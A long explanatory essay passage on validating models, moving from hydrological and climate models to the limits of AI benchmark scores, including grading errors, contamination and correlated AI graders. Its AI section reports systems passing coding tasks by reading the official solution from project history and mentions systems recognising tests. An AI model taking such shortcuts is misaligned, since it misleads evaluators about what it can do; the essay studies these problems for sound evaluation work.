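In *Getting the right answers for the right reasons* (2006), another hydrologist, James Kirchner, argued that a model with many adjustable parameters can match the observed flows even if its account of the catchment is unrealistic, and that hydrologists needed tests that could expose this. If nine-tenths of the river's flow really comes from rain, the snowmelt model gives the right answers for the wrong reasons in every year of the record. Snowmelt and rain often differ chemically, so hydrologists might have found the mistake by sampling the river water, without waiting for an unusual year.

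### GLUE and limits of acceptability

Beven's remedy is to keep all the acceptable models. In Generalised Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE), the method he developed with Andrew Binley, the modeller draws thousands of parameter sets at random and runs the model with each. The modeller discards sets that score below a chosen threshold and uses all the rest to make predictions, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

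In the example, the modeller might try evenly spaced values of a from 0 to 1, with b equal to 1 − a. All the resulting models fit the record perfectly, so they count equally. For the year with more rain than snowmelt, they predict flows from 100 to 120, with the middle 90 per cent between 101 and 119. Reporting this range is more honest than choosing one model and reporting only its prediction of 118.

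Statisticians and some hydrologists have objected to how GLUE produces such ranges. The modeller chooses both the score and the threshold, and a different choice gives a different range, so "90 per cent" is not a probability in the ordinary sense. Mantovan and Todini argued in 2006 that the method is also incoherent, because it may not make proper use of new data. For instance, if the modeller scores parameter sets by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, a hundred years of data may give much the same scores as ten, and the range barely narrows. In 2008 Stedinger and colleagues applied GLUE to a simple problem for which standard statistics gives the correct answer, and GLUE with its usual informal scores did not reproduce that answer.

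Beven responds that the standard methods rely on assumptions that do not hold for rivers, because they treat errors as random and give them a definite statistical form. If a rain gauge misses the same kind of storm every winter, ten more winters add much less information than these methods assume, and the methods may assign high confidence to the wrong parameters. His later paper *On hypothesis testing in hydrology* (2018) states that no existing method deals adequately with errors that come from lack of knowledge.

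The critics have the better case when the errors are well understood. But neither approach helps with the rain-and-snowmelt example, because the record contains no information about a and b separately. The range of 101 to 119 depends entirely on the initial assumption that every value of a was equally likely.

Beven has since moved from scores towards limits of acceptability. Before running the model, the modeller estimates how wrong the measurements could be and decides how far a prediction may miss. Suppose the limit is 5 units and the gauge reads 117 in the year with extra rain. An acceptable model must predict between 112 and 122. Of the models whose weights add up to 1, only those where *a* is at least 0.6 meet this limit. The snowmelt model is rejected because it predicted 102.

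Setting the limits beforehand stops the modeller from loosening them to save a favourite model. It also allows every model to fail, whereas a search for the best model always selects one. The choice of limits is still partly a judgement. One faulty rain gauge can eliminate a good model if the limits are too tight, and limits that are too wide won't eliminate any models.

The limits can also depend on what the model is for. In *On (in)validating environmental models*, Beven, Lane and colleagues applied limits of acceptability to a model meant for studying flood management. The model did not meet the limits across the full range of flows, but some versions were acceptable for flood peaks, the flows that mattered for that use.

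### How to divide the record

Modellers typically calibrate on the first 60 or 70 per cent of a record and test on the rest. Maier, Zheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *On how data are partitioned in model development and evaluation* that few of them explain why. If most of the floods came late in the record, the model is calibrated on few floods and then tested on many. On a different river, the same split might make the test far too easy.

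Maier and colleagues compare calibration to homework and testing to an exam. The exam should use different questions, or students could pass by memorising the answers, but it should cover the same topics. They therefore want every relevant type of event to appear in both the calibration and testing parts of the record.

This seems to contradict Klemeš, who deliberately made the two parts different. Maier and colleagues reconcile the two approaches by treating success under familiar conditions as a prerequisite for success under new ones. A balanced split is suitable for a model that people will use in a climate like the one in the record, but a model for a drier climate also needs to pass the differential test.

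Shen, Tolson and Mai (2022), in *Time to Update the Split-Sample Approach in Hydrological Model Calibration*, went further and questioned whether modellers should hold back data at all. They tried 50 ways of dividing the record with two models in 463 US catchments, then checked the results against a later period they had kept separate. Calibrating on older data and validating on newer data did worse in every analysis. The most reliable choice was to calibrate on all the available data and skip validation. Arsenault (2018) had reached a similar conclusion with two models in three North American catchments, where longer calibration periods gave more reliable parameters.

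It makes sense that a model calibrated on more years predicts better, but a split-sample test also shows how much to trust the model. Without that test, a modeller can judge the model only by its fit to past data. Shen and colleagues relied on withheld data to make their case against withholding it. Their later period came from the same 35 years of records, so it can't show how well the refitted models would perform in a climate outside that range. Eos called the study impressive but said that other types of model still needed testing.

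Shen (2023), in *Rethinking the Split-Sample Approach in Hydrological Model Calibration*, recommends that modellers run their validation tests first, then recalibrate on all the data before anyone uses the model. That way, a failed test can still warn them of a problem, and the final calibration includes the recent years. The final model is probably better than the one that passed the test, but its parameters are new and no withheld data remain to check them.

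## Why do climate scientists rely on models they cannot verify?

A hydrologist who wants to know how well a model simulates drought can look for a past drought in the river's record. Climate scientists have no thermometer readings from a world with twice the preindustrial level of carbon dioxide. They still have to project that world's climate, and governments plan around the results.

Oreskes contrasts climate scientists with weather forecasters, who soon find out whether they were right and can correct their models. Nobody can correct a forecast for 2100 this way while it is still useful. Averages are easier to predict than daily weather, so meteorologists can give a typical January temperature for the next year or two from the Earth's orbit and tilt. Oreskes doubts that anyone can do the same for 2153, because volcanoes, ocean currents and the sun's output vary less regularly.

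In her view, scientists' successful predictions have mostly been of systems that repeat, so for the distant future she recommends "what if" scenarios of the likely consequences of different choices. Climate projections already take roughly this form, since they give the warming to expect from a given amount of greenhouse gas emissions. But a government comparing two scenarios still needs a reason to trust the model that links emissions to warming. Climate scientists give four main reasons: the models use known physics, they reproduce past climates, old projections have done well, and different models agree.

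### Known physics

A global climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into blocks, much as a groundwater model divides an aquifer, and calculates how air, water and heat move between them using long-established laws such as the conservation of energy. Easterbrook (2010), in *Verification and Validation of Earth System Models*, describes how modellers test the program in stages. They may start with a two-dimensional flow whose exact solution they know, then simulate a single column of air, then a planet covered entirely by ocean. Modellers can automate much of the verification (in the engineers' sense), including checks that no water or carbon goes missing. Experts judge whether the full simulation is realistic enough.

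Clouds are the main weak point. They are much smaller than the blocks, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas and adjustable parameters. Clouds also affect how much heat the Earth loses as it warms, which largely determines how far it will warm:

warming = F / λ

F is the forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre. λ is how much more heat the planet sheds to space for each degree of warming. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air gives a forcing of about 3.7. If λ is 1.2, the planet eventually warms by 3.1 °C, and if λ is 0.8, by 4.6 °C. Scientists call this eventual warming the equilibrium climate sensitivity. Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues point out in *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning‐Based Earth System Models* that the conservation of mass and energy puts no useful limit on it. Known physics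 therefore gives strong grounds for expecting warming, but much weaker grounds for predicting how much.

The philosophers Norton and Suppe defended climate modelling more broadly in *Why Atmospheric Modeling Is Good Science* (2001). They argued that Oreskes and colleagues drew too sharp a line between models and observations. A satellite, for instance, measures radiation, and scientists need a model to turn its readings into temperatures. If dependence on models made a result untrustworthy, much of the data in science would be untrustworthy too. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects simulations as such, but it doesn't help much in choosing between a λ of 1.2 and one of 0.8.

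### Past climates

Models also reproduce much of the climate of the past 150 years. Ullrich and colleagues call this necessary but insufficient, because the record covers a short, fairly stable period and only one of the many courses the weather could have taken.

Ice ages provide a larger contrast, similar to the one in Klemeš's differential split-sample test. Zhu and colleagues (2021) used CESM2, a recent American climate model, to simulate the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. The simulated world was more than 11 °C colder than the pre-industrial one, but estimates from fossils and other natural records are nearer 6 °C. CESM2 reproduces today's climate well, so the usual comparisons had not exposed the problem.

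These tests need additional assumptions. Nobody measured ice-age temperatures directly, and a model could be wrong about the effect of the ice sheets but right about the effect of carbon dioxide.

### What happened to the old projections

Some climate projections are now old enough to check, as hydrologists did with groundwater forecasts. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed. It counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95 per cent range for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten projections met this test, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

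The forcings that modellers assumed were often wrong, since these depend largely on how much people emit. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming per unit of forcing:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The correction matters most for James Hansen and colleagues' 1988 projection. Its middle scenario overestimated warming by about 54 per cent, but the scenario's forcing grew 27 per cent faster than actual forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of roughly 21 per cent, which is within the uncertainty of the comparison.

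The correction can also make a projection look worse. Several models from the 1970s left out the slow uptake of heat by the ocean, which made them respond too strongly. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. The two errors largely cancelled out, as the errors did in Nebraska's Blue River model. A projection that Mitchell published in 1970 scored 0.91 out of 1 for temperature, one of the best results. It scored only 0.41 for warming per unit of forcing and failed the consistency test on that measure. Broecker, who made one of the other projections, titled a 2017 article *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons*.

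This is still the best evidence against Oreskes's view that long-range forecasts will probably be wrong. Hausfather and colleagues included every early paper they found that met their criteria, so their sample is less selective than those in the groundwater audits. In 1970 many scientists thought the world had been cooling, and anyone who extended the recent trend would have missed the warming that came. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, went further, taking the results as a sign that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". That claim is harder to accept, because most of the models checked were far simpler than today's. The check also covered only average global temperature, so a model could pass it and still be badly wrong about rainfall in Spain.

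### Tuning to the temperature record

Climate modellers call calibration "tuning". Without it, a simulated climate would drift away from the real one. But as with groundwater models, tuning makes a good fit to the past weaker evidence for the model.

Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) describe one case unusually frankly in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match*. In 2013 their group in Hamburg corrected some programming errors in its atmosphere model, and the climate sensitivity doubled to about 7 °C. The previous version had already warmed more than the real world. The group decided to tune the new one to match the temperature record, aiming for a sensitivity of about 3 °C. The most effective adjustment was to make shallow clouds mix more with the air around them. The finished model had a sensitivity of 2.8 °C and matched the past century's warming very well, which was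 expected because the group had tuned it to do so.

Other groups differ in how they treat the record. Mauritsen and Roeckner cite a survey of 23 modelling centres in which 35 per cent called twentieth-century warming an important target, while 30 per cent did not consider it at all during development. They also say modellers may have discarded some very sensitive models, though nobody knows how often this happens. If it is common, the spread among published models understates the uncertainty.

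There is more than one way to match the record. Tiny particles from burning fuel, called aerosols, cool the planet by an uncertain amount, and a modeller can offset a high sensitivity with strong aerosol cooling. For warming that is still under way, the ocean's uptake of heat has to go into the formula as well:

warming so far = F / (λ + k)

Here k, the heat that the deep ocean absorbs for each degree of warming, is set to 0.96. A model with λ = 1.65 and a forcing of 2.6 gives 1.0 °C of warming. A more sensitive model, with λ = 0.85, gives the same 1.0 °C if stronger aerosol cooling reduces the forcing to 1.8. If carbon dioxide then adds 4 watts per square metre of forcing to both, total warming reaches 2.5 °C in the first model and 3.2 °C in the second.

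The shape of the temperature record helps to distinguish the two versions. Mauritsen and Roeckner used similar numbers in a slightly fuller calculation and found that the sensitive version with strong aerosol cooling was too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then levelled off, while greenhouse gas forcing kept rising, so the cooling can't cancel that forcing in every decade.

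### Can the same data count twice?

Contrary to many climate scientists, Steele and Werndl (2013) argue in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* that data used to tune a model can also support it. They take a Bayesian view, in which evidence supports one hypothesis over another if the evidence was more probable under the first.

Scientists can use the same data to tune models and to help choose between them without making a logical error. Suppose models A and B each have one uncertain setting with four equally plausible values. Under model A, the probability of the observed temperatures is 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 or 0.1, depending on the value. Under model B, it is 0.6 for one value and 0 for the rest. Tuning each model to the data means choosing the value that gives 0.6. The data also support A over B by two to one, because the average probability across the four values is 0.3 for A and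 0.15 for B.

Someone who saw only the two tuned models would miss this, since both give 0.6. The Bayesian method penalises B for needing a lucky setting, but only if the modeller reports how the other settings performed and how plausible each was beforehand. That is feasible for a simple model, but a full climate model can take weeks to run once, and modelling centres usually publish the tuned version. In *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues ask the centres at least to document their tuning, so that others can allow for it when combining models.

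Steele and Werndl do think modellers can misuse old evidence by counting it twice. A detective who names a suspect because of an earring at the crime scene can't then cite the earring as further proof. Likewise, modellers who chose their equations to fit the temperature record can't then cite that record as further evidence for the model.

They worry more about whether past data is relevant. If the climate behaves differently once it is much warmer, past data may be of little use in judging which model will predict it best. Testing the models on held-back years would not help, because those years come from the same climate as the rest of the record.

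### Family resemblance

Since the 1990s, modelling centres have run the same experiments and pooled the results in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Agreement among thirty of these models is weaker evidence than agreement among thirty independent ones, because many are related. *Climate model genealogy* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) found that most models in the project's fifth round were closely related to their predecessors, and that some shared ideas and code with other models. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma and colleagues, 2022) later reconstructed a family tree of 167 models.

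A standard formula shows how much this can matter:

effective number of models = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With thirty models and a correlation of 0.3, the average of all of them is only about as reliable as the average of three independent ones. (The 0.3 is invented. Nobody can measure the correlation between errors in projections for 2100.)

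The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd has defended agreement among models as evidence in a series of papers since 2009. She argues that this agreement matters because models that differ in many other ways share a core, the physics by which greenhouse gases warm the planet, which laboratory measurements and other evidence independently support. The models also match many kinds of observation besides temperature. Her argument is persuasive for the basic claim that greenhouse gases cause warming, but less so for cloud formulas, where models may share an assumption that has little independent support.

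The philosopher Wendy Parker has argued that agreement among climate models is not a reliable sign that a result is right. Dethier (2024) mostly accepts this but makes an exception for questions whose rival answers exclude each other, such as whether or not people caused most of the recent warming. Agreement can be stronger evidence on those questions, but it is weak evidence when the rival answers are compatible, such as overlapping ranges of future warming.

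### Emergent constraints

Scientists have also tried to learn from how models disagree, using a method called an emergent constraint. Suppose models that simulate more of some measurable quantity today also project more warming in the future. A scientist plots the warming against that quantity, draws a line through the points, measures the quantity in the real world and reads the future warming off the line.

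Hall and Qu published a well-known example in 2006. Models in which snow retreats strongly as spring warms the land also show strong retreat under climate change. The physical reason is clear, since in both cases melting snow uncovers darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. The relationship held in the next generation of models.

Constraints on climate sensitivity have done worse. Schlund and colleagues (2020) tested 11 published constraints, mostly derived from CMIP's fifth round of models, on models from the sixth. Nearly all were weaker, many much weaker, and the resulting ranges for sensitivity were about 50% wider on average. Modellers had changed how they represented clouds, so a quantity that tracked sensitivity in the old models no longer did in the new ones.

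Some of the original relationships may also have arisen by chance. A scientist who tries 1,000 unrelated quantities will find about 50 that correlate with sensitivity at the usual 5 per cent level, and the models' shared ancestry makes such chance correlations more likely. Even a relationship that holds in every model may not hold on Earth if all the models leave out the same process.

### When some models run hot

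Hausfather, quoted in Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem*, says that about a fifth of the models in the sixth round warm by 5 °C or more when carbon dioxide doubles. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a philosophy conference paper, notes that these models nonetheless represented physical processes in sophisticated ways and did well on many measures. This looks like the complexity paradox again, since the added realism had not made it easier to tell whether the models were right.

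Under the usual practice of "model democracy", every climate model counts equally. BloombergQuint's *Why Are Some Climate Models Running Red Hot?* reports that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, ended this practice in its sixth assessment and gave less emphasis to the "hot" models, which project unusually high warming. The panel drew on evidence from ancient climates, observed temperatures, ocean heat and models of individual processes, as Lange (2022) explains in *Too Hot To Be True*. According to Reason's *Climate Change*, this lowered the projected warming by 0.2 to 0.7 °C, depending on the scenario.

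Assessors reasonably weighted models by how well they matched observed warming. Because they used those observations to set the weights, the weighted projection's match with them is not further evidence that the projection is accurate.

People who study floods or crop failures need daily rainfall from particular models, which the IPCC's adjusted figures for global warming don't supply. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* describes proposals to keep the hot models from distorting such studies. One option is to study the effects of 2 °C of warming, whatever year a model reaches it. *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) argues that the hot simulations are still useful as "what if" cases. An engineer designing a dam, for example, might well want to see one, even if it is unlikely.

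### Adequate for what?

The IPCC gave the hot models less weight for global warming, but not for some other variables. This makes sense if a model can be good enough for one use and not for another, which is the idea behind Parker's (2020) view in *Model Evaluation*.

Parker shares the worry of Oreskes and colleagues about overconfidence, but she thinks even their word "confirmation" can mislead. Modellers know from the start that parts of a climate model are false, so there is little point in gathering evidence that the model is true. And someone who hears that observations have confirmed a model may trust results that nobody has tested. Evidence can support the narrower hypothesis that the model is adequate for a stated purpose. Steele and Werndl give the example of a hypothesis that a model can predict the change in average surface temperature over the next fifty years to within 0.5 °C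 under a particular emissions scenario.

Rykiel tied validation to a stated use, and Parker adds that adequacy depends on who uses the model, by what method and in what circumstances. Very accurate equations may be inadequate for explaining something to people who can't follow them. Large errors may be harmless if they reliably cancel where people will use the model.

Scientists can test a model directly for some uses. Forecasters, for example, can compare a model's two-day predictions of dangerous storm surges with what happened in a sample of storms. For climate in 2100 there are only indirect tests, such as comparison with past warming, and Parker acknowledges that it can be hard to tell how much these show. The philosopher Joel Katzav concluded that adequacy is the wrong standard for climate models, and that scientists should ask only whether a model's results are real possibilities.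 Parker replies that showing what is possible is itself a purpose, and an easier one to meet. Her reply saves her account, but planners usually hope to learn much more from a projection than what could happen.

Another objection is that somebody has to decide what counts as adequate. A model with an error of 0.5 °C may be good enough for a negotiator comparing two emissions targets but useless to a farmer whose crop fails above a certain temperature. The choice depends on how bad a mistake would be and for whom, and climate science can't settle that. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, accept this and argue that scientific assessment should openly take such practical goals into account. That seems right, provided people set the standard before they see how the model performs, as Beven does with his limits of acceptability.

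Judging whether a result is adequate for its purpose is harder when the people who make it never meet the people who use it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy can then be a poor way to judge quality. Her example is data about microbes, but many researchers also download climate simulations that somebody else made for another purpose.

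### Likelihood and confidence

In the spring of 1997, the US National Weather Service gave Grand Forks, North Dakota, estimates of 47.5 and 49 feet for how high the Red River might rise. Oreskes recounts that the town prepared for up to 51 feet, but the river reached 54. The forecasters had warned that the estimates were uncertain, but local officials treated them as facts.

The IPCC tries to make uncertainty harder to overlook by grading it in two ways. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, where "likely" means at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and describes how well founded a finding is, given the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence. Someone who has tossed a coin 1,000 times and seen about 500 heads can put the chance of heads at 50 per cent with high confidence. They might also say 50 per cent for a bent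 coin that nobody has tossed, but with low confidence.

In 2021 the IPCC judged it very likely that climate sensitivity lies between 2 and 5 °C. It had high confidence in the lower limit but only medium confidence in the upper one, a difference that a single probability would not have shown.

The panel has also used the scale to allow for errors that models share. In its 2013 assessment, it took the range that contained the middle 90 per cent of the models' results for warming by the end of the century. It could have called that range "very likely" if the models had been independent and unbiased. Instead it called the range "likely", which allows up to a one-in-three chance that the real warming will fall outside it. The panel used judgement to decide how far to lower the rating, because the models' results alone could not show how large the shared errors were.

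## Which steps from a test score to a claim about an AI system go unchecked?

When an AI system scores 80 per cent on a programming test, people often conclude that it can do most of a programmer's work. That conclusion takes several steps, and each depends on an auxiliary assumption that the score can't confirm. One such assumption, that the stars were close, misled the astronomers who tested Copernicus's theory.

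### The steps for one programming benchmark

SWE-Bench Pro is a widely used programming benchmark built from changes that people made to real software projects. For each task, the AI system gets the project as it was before the change, along with a written request, and has to write the code. It passes if its code passes automatic tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI uses such results in its decisions about safety and release.

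| Step | What has to be true | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | The tests pass code that works and fail code that doesn't | Programmers review the tasks and tests |
| Ability | The system passed because it can program | A rerun on new tasks, with the answers out of reach |
| Other tasks | It programs as well on other projects | Tasks from projects outside the benchmark |
| Use | It does as well for the people who rely on it | Records of its work for them |

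### Checking the grading

OpenAI audited the grading of SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. After AI agents examined these, a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. Software engineers reviewed the same tasks separately, five to a task, and judged 249 broken, or 34 per cent of the benchmark. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 per cent and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. Nobody in this audit reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate may be too low. However, an outside programmer checked the whole set and judged only 15 to 24 per cent of tasks unsolvable (*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*).

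Some of the hidden tests were too strict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for one space where the test expected two, so a system that followed the instructions would fail. Other tests were too lax and passed unfinished work. Strict tests lower the score and lax tests raise it, so the errors can partly cancel, as they did in the Blue River forecast.

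The engineers named lax tests as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks. That leaves about a quarter of the tasks where good work might fail, so a system that worked only from the instructions should have struggled to score much above 75 per cent. The best system scored 80.3 per cent. It may have guessed what the hidden tests required, it may already have known some of the answers, or the engineers may have judged the tasks too harshly.

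### Errors in the answer key

The people who write a test's answer key can also make mistakes. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems and their solutions from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, but its initial score was lower. When the specialists rechecked several answers marked wrong, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in each case Astra's answer matched the corrected one. Two other problems left a convention unspecified, so Chandra and colleagues accepted more than one answer.

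The specialists had a reason to recheck a solution when Astra disagreed with it, but if Astra had made the same mistake as the answer key, nobody would have noticed. Two independent calculations seldom contain the same mistake, but some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so their calculations were not always independent of Astra's.

Older physics benchmarks have many more such errors. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review 250 questions from four benchmarks. Another OpenAI system, GPT-5.6-Sol, had failed every attempt at these questions, according to the benchmarks' own grading. The physicists blamed the question or its answer key in 143 cases, the grader in 95 and the AI system in only 12. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, an equal quantity.

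On one of the four, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the system's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent after the physicists dropped 86 faulty questions. But the number of right answers barely changed, going from about 96 out of 202 to about 91 out of 116. Because the physicists reviewed only questions that the system had failed, dropping one could hardly lower its score. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores come from different sets of questions, but add that the system had often solved the dropped ones correctly.

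Their results for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and similar materials, are more convincing. The physicists reviewed questions whether or not the system had answered them correctly. They repaired 29 and dropped only one, and the score still rose from 61 to 87 per cent.

### When graders agree

Many developers use AI systems as graders, often several at once, and treat their agreement as a sign that the grade is right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this with ten AI graders that had to choose the better of two replies. They compared each choice with a trusted label. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.206, and they put this into the same formula that gives the effective number of climate models:

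10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5

So the ten graders together provided about as much evidence as three or four independent ones.

More accurate graders shared even more of their errors. Three leading AI systems from different companies each chose correctly 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. If two graders are each wrong on 8 per cent of items and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.64 per cent. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 5 per cent, so when one errs, the other does too about 60 per cent of the time.

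*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate systems share more errors, as do systems from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues found that the developer made little difference among the leading systems, so using graders from three companies may not reduce shared errors much.

Some of these shared errors may be errors in the labels. If a label is wrong, every grader that chooses correctly appears to make the same mistake. This matters most for accurate graders, because they make so few real errors that a few bad labels could account for a large share of their apparent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI grader agreed with each other more than with human labels. It considered several explanations, including overly literal reading by the graders and disagreement among the human raters, but its data couldn't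 distinguish between them. Competent people would have to recheck the disputed items to find out which explanations are right.

Without such a check, agreement among graders shows only that they are consistent with one another. A grader can still become the accepted standard, much like a surveyor's benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of Perspective API, a program that many evaluations use to score toxic language despite its known biases.

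### Construct validity

Even perfect grading shows only how many tasks the system passed. To call the score a measure of "programming ability" or "safety", somebody has to show that the test measures that quality. Psychologists face the same problem with intelligence and personality, which they can't observe directly. They call such a quality a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures it. They look for several kinds of evidence, which the invented tax test can illustrate:

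- **Content validity:** the 500 questions cover the subjects that customers ask about, including awkward ones such as inheritance.
- **Convergent validity:** the test ranks AI systems in much the same order as other tests of tax knowledge.
- **Discriminant validity:** it ranks them differently from tests of something else, such as general reading ability.
- **Predictive validity:** systems that score higher later make fewer mistakes with customers.

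Of these, only predictive validity requires checking what happens after the test. A test could meet the other three and still not support a claim about customers.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark designers support their claims. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, an AI system cut them to 522, and 29 experts chose the final 445.

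Of these papers, 78 per cent defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53 per cent gave any evidence of construct validity. About 35 per cent compared their benchmark with similar ones, and 31 per cent compared it with a more realistic setting.

Just 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. On the tax test, a score of 92 per cent on 500 questions has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, so a rival that scored 90 might be just as good. Small gaps are common among leading systems. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study in which 29 of 60 popular benchmarks were highly saturated, meaning the top systems' scores had bunched together.

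The review's percentages are fairly rough. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. Bean and colleagues judged what the papers reported and did not test the benchmarks, so a benchmark may be good even if its designers gave no evidence of validity.

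### Safety tests that disagree

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, did test them, by giving 53 AI systems 56 benchmarks, 39 on safety and 17 on capability. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure, then compared how they ranked the systems. They set aside eight benchmarks whose scores were too close together or too sensitive to answer format.

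Capability tests with the same label mostly ranked the systems alike, but safety tests often did not. Among tests of bias, or of whether a system refuses harmful requests, the correlation between two tests' rankings was often near zero and sometimes negative. A company could therefore choose a "refusal" test on which its system looks safe, even if the system ranks near the bottom on another "refusal" test.

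The capability tests had the opposite problem, with convergent validity but little discriminant validity. Tests of reasoning ranked systems in nearly the same order as tests of knowledge, so the two labels may describe a single general ability.

One well-known test of bias, BBQ, seems to measure mostly reasoning. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased system might say John, but so might one that reasons badly. AI systems' rankings by accuracy on BBQ resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias test for which companies publish a score with a new system.

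Tests marked in the same format, such as multiple choice, tended to rank systems alike even when their labels differed. In one analysis, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared label did. Some of the apparent agreement among benchmarks may therefore come from how they are marked, much as related climate models can agree because they share code.

The safety tests could all be sound even though they disagree. Desai and colleagues suggest that safety may have many aspects, and a system that refuses to help with weapons may still insult people. In that case the fault would lie in giving the tests one name, which would still mislead anyone who reads only the name.

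### One score, several explanations

Two AI systems can get the same score for different reasons, just as two aquifer models can fit the same wells. Suppose a system has memorised a share m of a benchmark's answers and can solve a share s of the rest:

score = m + (1 − m) × s

A system that has memorised none of the answers and can solve 80 per cent of the tasks scores 80 per cent. A system that has memorised the answers to 60 per cent of the tasks and can solve half of the others gets the same score, because 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. On new tasks of the same difficulty, the first would still score 80 per cent, but the second would score 50 per cent.

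Testers use the term contamination for benchmark questions or answers getting into a system's training data, which is hard to avoid when the tasks come from public websites. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports clear signs of contamination in that benchmark, which SWE-Bench Pro was meant to replace. Every leading system that OpenAI tested could reproduce the wording or the official solution of some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID alone.

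OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had thought almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting called "edit_only", which the instructions didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software's developers had added this setting in a later version.

Another explanation is a shortcut in the task. The files for SWE-Bench Pro included each project's full history, which contained the official solution. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company Datacurve found that two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus had passed by reading the answer in more than 12 per cent of the runs it reviewed. Datacurve has an interest in this finding because it makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, but The Decoder reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro for the same reason.

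More tasks of the same kind would not tell these explanations apart. It takes a different kind of observation:

| Explanation of the score | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| Memorised answers | The score falls on tasks written after the system's training |
| A shortcut in the files | The score falls once testers remove the shortcut |
| Recognition of the test | The system behaves differently in ordinary use |
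| Real skill | The score survives all of these changes |

Testers can run some of these checks easily. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, for example, the testers hid each project's history and blocked access to GitHub, the website that hosts the projects. They warn that more capable systems may still find other ways around the task. The verdict in the last row of the table is provisional, because a score can pass every known check and still be misleading.

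Memorisation doesn't always undermine a test score. In *TheoPhysEval*, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 problems with web access and 46 without it. Chandra and colleagues take such small differences as a sign that leading AI systems have memorised much of the physics literature. Knowing the literature by heart would also make a physicist better, because knowing its methods is part of the skill. Memorised answers would spoil the test, but the answers to these problems were unpublished. Experts could have leaked a few by using AI tools, though probably not enough to explain a score of 49.

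### From the benchmark to other tasks

An AI system may have a real skill that doesn't extend far beyond the benchmark. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score may not predict how a system handles larger ones.

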